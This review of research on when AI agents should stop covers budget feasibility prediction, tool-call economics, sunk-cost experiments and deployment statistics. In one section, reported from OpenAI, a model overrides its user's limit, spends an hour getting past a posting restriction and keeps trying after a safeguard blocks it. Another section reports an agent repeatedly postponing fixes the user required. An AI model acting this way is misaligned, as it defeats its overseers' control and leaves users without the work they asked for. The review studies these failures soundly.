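In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recognise partway through a run that they won't finish within a budget. They first recorded a complete run without a budget constraint. Then, for each turn before the last, they showed the same model everything up to that point, along with the tokens or other resources used so far, and asked whether it could still finish the task within a stated budget. The model answered with a range for how much more it would need, or with "impossible". It never saw later turns, and its answers couldn't affect the run.

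They used five models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B) in four environments:

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The budget was 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1 asks questions that need several facts from a search tool. The budget was 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench allowed up to 160 turns per software issue, with a token budget that depended on the model.
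- Warehouse simulates an electronics supplier, using demand data from a real distributor. The budget covered money, time and storage space.

Warehouse runs have no built-in definition of success, so the researchers paired each run with a cash target and resource limits. They set these targets and limits so that half of the runs met them and half didn't.

In runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their ratings changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping could save little. The models also tended to underestimate the resources they still needed, as other agents did when predicting their token use.

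It may be reasonable for agents to recognize some failures late. The researchers scored each verdict by how the run ended, so if an agent has an even chance of success at the midpoint and doesn't predict failure, that counts as a missed warning if the run later fails. This matters less in Sokoban, where pushing a box into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Agents didn't reliably get better at judging feasibility as they gained experience of the task. Gemini's score for judging feasibility in Sokoban was 21.9 points higher over all turns than on the first turn alone, but Qwen's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

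### Solving tasks and judging them

The models that solved the most tasks were often not the best at judging their progress. The table's feasibility score is an F1 score averaged over the two verdicts. A model scores high if, for each verdict, it catches most of the cases where the verdict applies and seldom gives it wrongly.

| Environment | Highest success rate | Highest feasibility score | Most cost ranges containing the true cost |
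|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Opus 4.7 (71.9%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (58.2%) | GPT-5.2 Instant (44.3%) |
| Search-R1 | Opus 4.7 (75.8%) | Opus 4.7 (40.5%) | Sonnet 4.6 (36.5%) |
| Sokoban | Opus 4.7 (56.2%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (61.9%) | Opus 4.7 (46.4%) |
| Warehouse | not applicable | Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.0%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (50.2%) |

Lin and colleagues report a weak correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but they apply this figure to the accuracy of the cost ranges in one place and to the feasibility score in another. Recalculating from their published results for the three environments with a success rate gives a correlation of about 0.45 for both measures. Both correlations depend on Qwen3-235B, which solved the fewest tasks in all three environments. Among the other four models, those that solved more tasks weren't better at either kind of judgement. Developers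 therefore can't assume that an agent will learn when to stop just because it gets better at the work.

### Stopping when the agent says "impossible"

Even late warnings can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible". This would have saved from 28% (Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

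The savings differ greatly between environments. The ranges below cover the five models. A false alarm is an "impossible" verdict during a run that later succeeded.

| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms, as a share of verdicts checked |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19.4% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 10.8–48.0% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7.0–50.7% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 41.9–90.9% | 3.9–14.8% |

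Warehouse accounts for the largest savings and for 545 of the 562 false alarms. Its failures are also the most artificial, because the researchers set targets or limits that the recorded run didn't meet, and it may have been obvious early on that some could not be met. The SWE-bench results are more relevant to coding agents and quite encouraging, since four of the five models would have saved between a fifth and half of the tokens with no false alarms. But these results come from only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

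The false-alarm rates also understate the risk to a whole run, because the harness checks at every turn and a single false alarm ends the run. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, ten checks would end 18% of the runs that would otherwise succeed. Real false alarms probably cluster in the same runs, which would reduce the number of runs lost. The savings don't account for the tokens used to ask for a verdict at every turn.

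### Training agents to predict failure

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these judgements about Sokoban. They trained it first on examples with correct answers, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct "impossible" verdicts and narrow cost ranges that contained the true cost.

The examples alone raised the model's accuracy on feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were feasible, so always giving the same verdict would have scored 50%. The untrained model scored lower than that, and the researchers think it had the ability but needed to learn the answer format. Predicting precise cost ranges was harder. The share of predicted ranges that contained the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after both stages of training. Training on wider ranges could raise that share above 90%, but the predictions were then too imprecise to be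 much use.

Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. In two attempts, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned a small reward on half the cases.

Training worked much less well on software issues. The trained model judged feasibility correctly in only 28.9% of SWE-bench cases, and only about half of its answers had the right format. Skills also transferred poorly between tasks. Models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 and tested on the other earned 17–36% of the reward they had earned on their original task.

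Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the acting agent itself to state, with each action, its chance of eventually succeeding. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, the reward for the estimate is

1 − (c − Y)².

The average reward is highest when c equals the true probability of success. If a run has a 30% chance of success, setting c to 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, while setting it to 0.8 gives 0.54.

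In a simulated household, training reduced the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12, without lowering its success rate. The agent mainly learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that a monitor that can only tell which tasks are hard is of little use after an agent has used 20,000 tokens, because it could have screened out the task before the run started. Stopping partway through is worthwhile only if the run provides new evidence about whether it will succeed. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, to see how much of a monitor's apparent skill remains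 when task difficulty is held constant.

### Decisions before a task and during it

The contract experiment suggests that models act on their beliefs, but Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a failing search tool suggests that they don't. In the search experiment, two small models rarely answered even when, by their own estimates, answering was better than continuing. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

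In the contract experiment, the model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it could base the decision on that number, or at least avoid contradicting it. The search agents gave their probabilities in a separate copy of the conversation, so those numbers were not in their context when they chose what to do next.

The contract prompt also offered only two choices, accept or decline, stated the payoff for each outcome, and told the model to decline if it wasn't confident. For a search agent, stopping was one of several possible actions, and the standard prompt stated no penalty for continuing. Finally, the contract models included large commercial ones, while the search models whose beliefs were recorded had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

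Other research on single decisions partly supports the view that models act on their beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested models on simplified medical diagnoses. The models' stated probabilities didn't fully match the information their decisions revealed, but the differences were small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that models act as if they have degrees of belief, which their stated probabilities reflect only roughly.

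But models can also ignore their stated confidence in single decisions, so the difference isn't simply between deciding before a task and deciding during it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. To justify answering, a model needs 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, as in the contracts, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100.

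The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. When the penalty was 5 or less, their decisions mostly agreed with their stated confidence, but at 10 or more they often didn't. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. A model that answers regardless of the penalty could therefore look rational at the contracts' stakes and still fail badly when the penalty for mistakes is higher.

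The researchers then calculated how the models would have scored if software had used their stated confidence to decide whether to answer. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of at least 10, all ten models would have done much better. But they would still have scored below zero, which is worse than never answering, because their confidence was too high.

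## Do agents weigh the price of another step and ignore what is already spent?

An agent that knew its exact chance of success could still stop at the wrong time. To stop at the right time, it would also have to weigh the expected gain from the next step against the resources that step would use, and ignore the resources it had already used. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can weigh the next step by letting them decide whether to call a tool, and whether they ignore past spending by giving them written stories about failing investments.

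### What a tool call gains

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured the gain from individual tool calls. (Shi and colleagues' paper on the built-in bias towards calling tools has the same main title.) They gave each model every task three times: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model. The gain from a call is

Δ = score with the tool − score without it.

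If a budget allows only K calls, they are best used on the K tasks with the largest positive gains. Suppose a model gets four questions in order, where searching would gain 0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.4, and the budget allows two searches. A model that searches whenever it can will use both searches on the first two questions and gain 0.7. Searching on the second and fourth would gain 1.0.

They tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six sets of tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. In one set, the models described 500 entities that people had mentioned in real conversations with ChatGPT. Another model scored the factual accuracy of each description from 0 to 1. The percentages in the table show how often the model searched.

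| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
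| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Three models searched almost every time. Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a lot. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but evidently for the wrong entities, since its score was the same as without search.

The last column overstates what any real rule could achieve, because it uses the better of two scores that are already known for each entity. Random variation between answers raises the values further, especially for GPT-5.5, which ran at a setting that makes its answers vary.

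Search can also make answers worse. It improved gpt-oss-120b's descriptions of 44% of the 350 entities that the model couldn't describe accurately from memory, but worsened its descriptions of 32% of the 150 that it could. When asked about "Sky Blue", the model described the colour from memory and scored 1. After a search, it described Coventry City football club, whose nickname is the Sky Blues, and scored 0.58.

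### How models respond to a stated price

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of price by telling the models what each search cost and that they had $10,000 for 500 questions. At $50 a search, for example, the budget covers 200 searches. The prompt also included the number of questions answered and searches made so far.

When the prompt also stated how many searches remained, most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the limit, followed by gpt-oss-120b. Llama and Mistral hardly responded to the price. When the models had to work out for themselves how many searches remained, none stayed within budget.

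They were also bad at choosing which questions to search for. With very small budgets, some models occasionally picked the question with the largest gain, but their choices got much worse as the budget grew. Mentioning the cost generally reduced the total gain from searching, slightly for most models and substantially for Llama and Mistral.

This only partly tests whether models weigh gains against prices. The prompt gave no dollar value for a correct answer, so the price mattered only because of the budget. When a search costs $20 or less, the budget covers one for every question, so a model has no stated reason to search less at $20 than at $5. The models also saw one question at a time, but finding the best allocation requires knowing the gains on all 500, so some of the shortfall was unavoidable. The models could still have avoided exceeding a limit stated in the prompt.

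### Estimating need from hidden states

Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a model would do poorly on a task without the tool. The classifier used the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For most of the open models, the classifier predicted this more accurately than the model did when asked.

The classifier then decided which tasks got the tool. The table shows scores when at most 40% of tasks could use it. The arithmetic tasks are word problems with large numbers, and their tool is a calculator.

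| Model | Entities, model decides | Entities, classifier decides | Arithmetic, model decides | Arithmetic, classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

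The classifier usually helped a little. Part of its advantage may come from ranking all the tasks before allocating any calls, while the models' own calls counted in the order they made them.

Predicting whether a model needs a tool is not enough, because the model may use the tool badly. On arithmetic problems, Mistral scored 0.52 without the calculator and 0.28 when it had to use it on every problem. Because Mistral used the calculator badly, its score also fell when a classifier assigned the calculator to problems Mistral was likely to get wrong. Classifiers trained to predict whether a call would help brought only small and inconsistent improvements. They have to anticipate what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

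### Three tasks with an explicit cost

Ding and colleagues discounted the reward for each exploratory step, so the best decision follows from the probabilities and the discount. They tested Qwen3-8B in three settings:

- In a puzzle, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, or choose one and end the game.
- In question answering, the agent can answer an obscure factual question from memory or look up a document first.
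- In file reading, the agent has to write code that loads a data file of unknown format. It can test one feature of the format at a time or run its code on a guess.

The best policy in the puzzle considers only the box most likely to hold the prize. Let q be that box's probability, γ the discount factor for each check, and V(S) the value of playing well with the set of boxes S. Then

V(S) = max{q, γ × [q + (1 − q) × V(S without that box)]}.

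The first term is the value of choosing the box now, and the second is the value of checking it first. With one box left, V is 1, because the agent knows where the prize is.

In one of their examples, boxes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ is 0.2. Choosing B immediately is worth 0.68. If the agent checks B first, it finds the prize with probability 0.68 and collects 0.2. If B is empty, the probability for C rises to 0.28/0.32 = 0.875, so choosing C is worth 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. Checking is therefore worth

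0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.175 = 0.192,

and the agent should choose B at once. With these probabilities, a check is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.71.

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B followed the best policy on 100 puzzles.

| Model could reason first | Probabilities in the prompt | Followed the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 11% | 0.441 |
| yes | no | 23% | 0.476 |
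| no | yes | 20% | 0.436 |
| yes | yes | 94% | 0.625 |

The best policy earned 0.649. Qwen needed both the probabilities and a chance to reason. In the example above, when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first, it checked A and then B, and chose C when the most it could earn was 0.04.

The 23% is a poor measure of the model's reasoning, because no agent can follow a policy that depends on probabilities it doesn't have. When the same example was given without probabilities, the model treated the boxes as equally likely, correctly worked out that a check wasn't worthwhile, and had no basis for preferring B.

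### When the agent has to estimate the odds

In question answering, the model has to estimate how likely it is to answer correctly from memory. When it always looked up a document, it was right 57.8% of the time. With γ at 0.3, a lookup is worth about 0.17 (0.3 × 0.578), so the model should answer from memory whenever its chance of being right is above about 17%.

Without reasoning, Qwen looked up a document for 97.7% of questions, regardless of how much a lookup reduced its reward. It had the highest accuracy of the agents tested (61.9%), but its average reward was only 0.244. With reasoning, it looked up a document for 61.4% of questions and its average reward was 0.283, though the size of the reduction still had only a weak effect on its choices.

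Ding and colleagues then asked the model how confident it was and corrected its stated confidence with a curve fitted to other questions. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. With the corrected confidence in its prompt, the model looked up documents more often when the penalty for a lookup was low and less often when it was high. Its average reward rose only slightly, to 0.293.

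In file reading, the best order of steps depends on their relative prices. If running code costs half as much as a test, the agent should often guess the format and run the code. If running code costs four times as much as a test, testing first makes more sense. The file name can help the agent guess, since a name containing "tsv" suggests tab-separated columns.

After reinforcement learning with these prices in the reward, the agent ran 2.13 tests per task, down from 2.67. But it didn't adapt to each task's prices. It always ran at least one test before its first attempt at the code, whatever the prices were. Similarly, in the failing-search experiment, charging Claude Haiku 4.5 for each call made it answer, but the timing of its answer still didn't depend on the evidence.

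A second agent received the same training, but with estimated format probabilities in its prompt. This agent did adapt, running code first more often when the penalty for doing so was low. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent. The difference was statistically significant when the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for a test, but not when it was two or four times as large. In those cases, always testing first was already a good policy.

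The estimates came from a small model trained on file names, which identified format features correctly only 67% of the time. Replacing the estimates with equal probabilities lowered the average reward to 0.251. Confidently wrong estimates lowered it to 0.203, well below the reward of the agent given no estimates. Supplying probabilities is therefore risky if they come from an overconfident agent.

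### Investing again in a failing division

People often persist with a failing project because they have already put money into it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and economists call a similar behaviour the sunk-cost fallacy. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment on escalation of commitment for OpenAI's o4-mini. In the scenario, a company gives $10 million to one of two divisions. Five years later, after learning how that division has done, the model splits another $20 million between the two.

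In the original experiment, people put the most money into the first division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. The later study repeated this test with the model and then changed the model's role in three further experiments, for a total of 6,500 trials.

| Role of the model | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investor who made the first choice | it failed | 23% of the new money to the same division |
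| Investor who made the first choice | it succeeded | 72% |
| New investor who inherited the choice | it failed | 26% |
| New investor who inherited the choice | it succeeded | 71% |
| Adviser to an executive | the executive wants to reinvest in a failing division | supported in 0 of 500 cases |
| Executive with an assistant | first choice failed | escalated in 46.2% of cases |
| Two equal partners | first choice failed | escalated in 99.2% of cases |
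| Executive with a personal stake | long-championed division is failing | 69% of the new money to that division |

When o4-mini played an individual investor, it moved money away from failing divisions. It moved slightly more when it had made the first investment choice itself, whereas people tend to put more money into a failing division they chose themselves.

The other adviser results are hard to interpret because Barkett and colleagues describe them in some places as support for the executive's plan and in others as support for escalation. The figures were 12.6% when the executive wanted to leave a failing division and 85.8% when the executive wanted to leave a successful one.

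The result for equal partners is striking, but the published figures are inconsistent. The average share of money going to one of the divisions is given as 46.2% for the executive with an assistant and 99.2% for the partners, identical to the escalation rates. Those two averages would give about 73% overall, but the paper reports 48.7%. The experiment also had no trials in which the first choice succeeded, so it can't show whether the pairs were responding to past investment or would have concentrated the money in one division anyway.

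The final experiment changed much more than past spending. The prompt described an executive who had championed the failing division for over two decades, owned stock options tied to it, and was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. Such a person has a future interest in supporting the division, because its recovery would protect their job and savings. The model may have been accurately playing a self-interested character, and the experiment had no comparison version without these pressures.

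### No effect in gpt-oss-120b

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tests this more directly by changing only whether the story mentions an earlier investment. It measures how much more often gpt-oss-120b continued a project when money had already been spent on it. The comparable effect in people is about 35 percentage points.

The twelve conditions, with 160 responses each, combined textbook or invented stories, a prompt that did or didn't name the experiment, and one of three personalities (agreeable, sceptical or unspecified). The effect was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 points in the others. Bose also cites Pagliaro's assessment of eight models, which found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects.

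The stories made the decision easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model apparently almost never continued in either version, so a small bias would be hard to detect. A story in which the two options were nearly balanced would be a more sensitive test.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B pairs of decisions with and without a feature that might bias them, and recorded their answers on a scale from 0 to 100%. The average shifts were small, at 4.3, 7.7 and 2.7 points respectively. These averages combine sunk cost with anchoring on an irrelevant number, neglecting base rates, and preferring the status quo, so they don't show how much sunk cost contributed, and shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Prompts meant to reduce this group of biases lowered accuracy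 by 4.4 points, so warning an agent about its biases may not help.

### Why the results differ

The studies that found a sunk-cost effect mostly gave the model a social role. In Barkett and colleagues' experiments, the same model withdrew money when it played an individual investor but invested heavily when its character depended on the division. Giving gpt-oss-120b a one-sentence personality did not change how it treated sunk costs, but that sentence gave it no reason to protect the project. The studies also used different models, so the role may not fully explain the different results.

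Models may also recognise famous experiments. When Bose named a classic experiment on conformity, the rate at which gpt-oss-120b agreed with an obviously wrong majority rose from 0% to 83%. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect. A model could instead have learned from textbooks to ignore sunk costs, and could apply that lesson as easily to an invented project as to a familiar one. That would be useful if the model also applied it to its own work.

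But agents have a harder task than the readers of these stories. A reader learns in a few sentences what has been spent and how likely the project is to succeed, then makes one decision. During a long run, an agent has to infer its chance of success from many tool results, and nobody prompts it to consider abandoning the task.

### Sunk costs inside an agent's run

None of these studies measures how an agent's own past effort in a run affects what it does next. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) comes closest. It gives search agents a prepared history of dead-end tool calls and measures how often they switch strategy. For comparison, it uses neutral histories made of documents that come from the same setting but don't mention the answer. The dead-end histories can reduce switching by more than their length explains, although the effect was near zero for one model,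 MiniMax.

This is the opposite of what should happen, since dead ends are normally a reason to try something else. But the agents hadn't done the work in those histories themselves, and they might have been imitating the earlier calls instead of trying to justify them.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small models repeat a tool call that has just failed, and attributes 83% of the effect to the surface form of the text in the history. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not reduce repetition. An agent that seems to persist because of effort already spent could therefore just be copying recent text.

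The long runs in ImpasseBench aren't evidence of a sunk-cost effect either. Agents usually had enough evidence early in the run to justify stopping, when they had put in little effort. Past effort can't easily explain why they continued at first, though it could have made stopping harder later.

A direct test would vary only past spending. An experimenter could give two copies of an agent the same history, but tell one that its earlier calls had cost $1 and the other that they had cost $50. Both would need the same remaining budget and the same stated price for future calls, because otherwise they could reasonably infer future prices from past ones. If the copy told $50 continued for longer, that would be a sunk-cost effect.

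## What do records of deployed agents show?

The experiments so far used tasks, tools and limits that researchers chose. Agents also do real work for companies and individual users. Developers publish accounts of some incidents, along with statistics on usage and spending, and users write about their own experience. These records show how long agents work and some of what goes wrong. They rarely show whether the last hour of a run was worthwhile, which depends on what the agent could have known by then and how much the user valued the result.

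### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company trained for long-running tasks and tested in limited internal use. When earlier models ran into a restriction in their environment, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes did things its users had not authorised.

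In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. Its user had told it to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction meant to prevent public posting, then published its results as the benchmark instructed. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a safeguard blocked its first attempt.

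Unlike the futile calls in ImpasseBench, the extra hour achieved what the agent was trying to do. In the rule p × V > c, the error was in V, the value of success. The agent acted as though publication was valuable when its user had ruled it out. A more accurate estimate of p, its chance of success, would not have stopped it and might have encouraged it.

OpenAI paused access to the model after such incidents. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember made them follow instructions for longer. Some of the unwanted behaviour may have come from losing track of instructions rather than from a drive to finish. Forgetting can't explain the second case, though, because the model wrote that it was working around the safeguard. OpenAI restored limited access after adding safeguards, and reported no serious repeat over the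 next several weeks.

The contrast with earlier models is consistent with the idea that training for long tasks makes agents more persistent. But OpenAI doesn't describe the reward it used or say how else the models differed, and the earlier models may have given up because they had run out of promising things to try. OpenAI also describes only selected incidents and doesn't say how many runs they came from, so we can't tell how common the behaviour was.

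### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. One task can take many turns, so a turn may be much shorter than a run.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

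These durations don't show whether persistence was useful. An agent may spend a 45-minute turn completing a difficult repair, or it may spend the last 40 minutes failing repeatedly. The reasons for stopping are more informative. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and the table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
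|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
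| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 17% of interruptions is the closest measure of over-persistence in these data, but it combines excessive work with slow responses and technical faults. Users with only about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they stop about 1.5% of turns because Claude is slow, hanging or doing too much.

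The true rate of over-persistence could be higher, because users can only interrupt wasted effort they notice. The most experienced users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in at most 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Long futile runs are therefore most likely to go unnoticed on the most complex tasks.

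The requests for credentials or access show that Claude sometimes hands back a task when it lacks something only the user can provide. They don't show how often it continued when it should have handed the task back. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but warns that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

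Anthropic argues that Claude could work alone for longer than it does in practice, which is closer to the opposite of over-persistence. When Anthropic's own staff used Claude, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But that figure measures how long a person would need, not how long the agent would run. An agent might finish such a task in 40 minutes and have no reason to continue.

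### Hours of agent work and what they cost

OpenAI has published statistics on how many hours a day its coding agent, Codex, works per user. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee using Codex in June 2026 had 2.5 hours of agent work a day, and the 99th percentile was 71 hours. Seventy-one hours a day is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, and OpenAI says its heaviest users' hours were spread over several agents working in parallel. A user's total could come from dozens of short runs or a few very long ones, so these figures don't show how long individual runs lasted.

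Other statistics describe task size. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. A model estimated those hours, and in an earlier post Vaughan (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't report how accurate the estimates were. The AgentTime experiments suggest that an agent may need far less time than a person for the same task.

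OpenAI has also published spending and success rates for its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. A follow-up from the same year, with the same main title, puts the October figures at $2,400 and $23,000. Both posts value usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so the figures aren't the company's own costs.

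Success rates rose too. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate went from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the kind of work:

- 79% for monitoring training runs
- 35% for launching training runs
- 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Dividing spending by successes would be misleading, because the spending figures cover a researcher's whole day of agent use, while the success rates cover only tasks whose length and outcome could be estimated. In the September analysis, OpenAI used an agent to classify outcomes and left out cases where the result was uncertain. This may have excluded some abandoned runs, which would be the most informative about stopping.

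Human help also makes the success rates harder to interpret. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If a researcher redirects an agent after an hour of fruitless work, the task may be recorded as a success even though the agent persisted too long.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers evidently value having agents highly, but additional work by those agents can still be worth little. If the first $1,400 spent on an agent in a day produces work worth $10,000 to a researcher and the last $1,000 produces nothing of value, the researcher should keep the agent but stop it sooner.

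### A developer's account of "continuation pressure"

Individual users can describe what an agent did after it had a clear instruction, which the statistics leave out. In an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, regular contributor Andrew Stellman describes using Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, while developing an open-source tool for finding software bugs. He used Cowork to plan the work, give instructions to a separate Claude Code agent and review the results.

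He had set no deadline and had told Cowork to fix every outstanding problem in the current release. It kept proposing to move some of them to a later release that he hadn't planned. It once postponed 11 of 15 problems found in a code review, and the next morning it proposed releasing the software with seven known bugs. In one message it repeated his instruction accurately but still kept a list of items to postpone. The Claude Code agent proposed similar postponements. When he asked Cowork to search roughly six weeks of conversations, it found more than a dozen such cases.

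He then gave a transcript to a new chat, which pointed out a broader pattern. Each reply ended with another action ready for him to approve, so he had to refuse explicitly if he wanted to stop. He calls this "continuation pressure".

The behaviour is mostly a form of stopping, although its name suggests over-persistence. An agent that postpones repairs the user has asked for is stopping too early, which resembles the unfinished work that Ryan Greenblatt saw from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An agent that proposes a next step and waits has also stopped. It uses no more tokens until the user replies, though it does use the user's attention. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read a draft, suggested that the model tries to close every open item except the conversation. Moving a bug to an imaginary release fits that description, because it takes the bug off the current list.

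Stellman's first rule required a safety pause in scripts that perform destructive operations, but the wider pattern didn't change. He then banned closing offers such as "want me to X", but replaced the ban within a day because the model could make the same offer in other words. Under his third rule, a reply should normally end when the work is done, without proposing more work or waiting to start it. The old endings didn't return over hundreds of turns. Similarly, in the controlled experiments, agents left code alone more often once their instructions made that an acceptable result.

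His evidence for the cause is much weaker. Much of it comes from asking the model to explain itself, and he warns that such explanations can be plausible but wrong. He also searched for cases that fit the pattern without counting how often the agents simply finished the work. He considers his rule's success preliminary, because only he and Soto had tried such a rule and he may have learned to avoid the problem himself.

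He compares the pattern to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers at Anthropic have traced sycophancy to training on human preferences. If raters prefer replies that offer a next step, a model could learn to offer one without ever being rewarded for completing a task.

### How instructions and products affect persistence

Developers also influence persistence directly. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. OpenAI has advertised GPT-5.5's tendency to keep working until a task is done. An agent that stops to ask the user a question or works through the night may therefore be doing what its developer intended.

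The product around the model also affects how long an agent works before stopping. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, and its Plan Mode may lead Claude to ask more questions. Codex has a Goal Mode, which Vaughan links to users' demand for agents that work for several hours. After every step, a harness can also repeat the instruction to finish, as the Repo2Run harness did in Matter's experiments.

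Suppose two products use the same repair agent, which never gives up on its own. One product returns the task to the user after 10 failed attempts, and the other after 40. On the tasks in the opening example, the agent would average 5.6 attempts in the first product and 12.0 in the second. Usage records would show it working more than twice as long in the second, although its training was identical.

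A change in who uses a product can have a similar effect, even if the model and each user's habits stay the same. Anthropic suggests that the longest turns may have become shorter after mid-January partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled. For example, if two in every thousand turns by existing users last more than 45 minutes and no turns by new users do, the overall share falls to one in a thousand once new users account for half of all turns.

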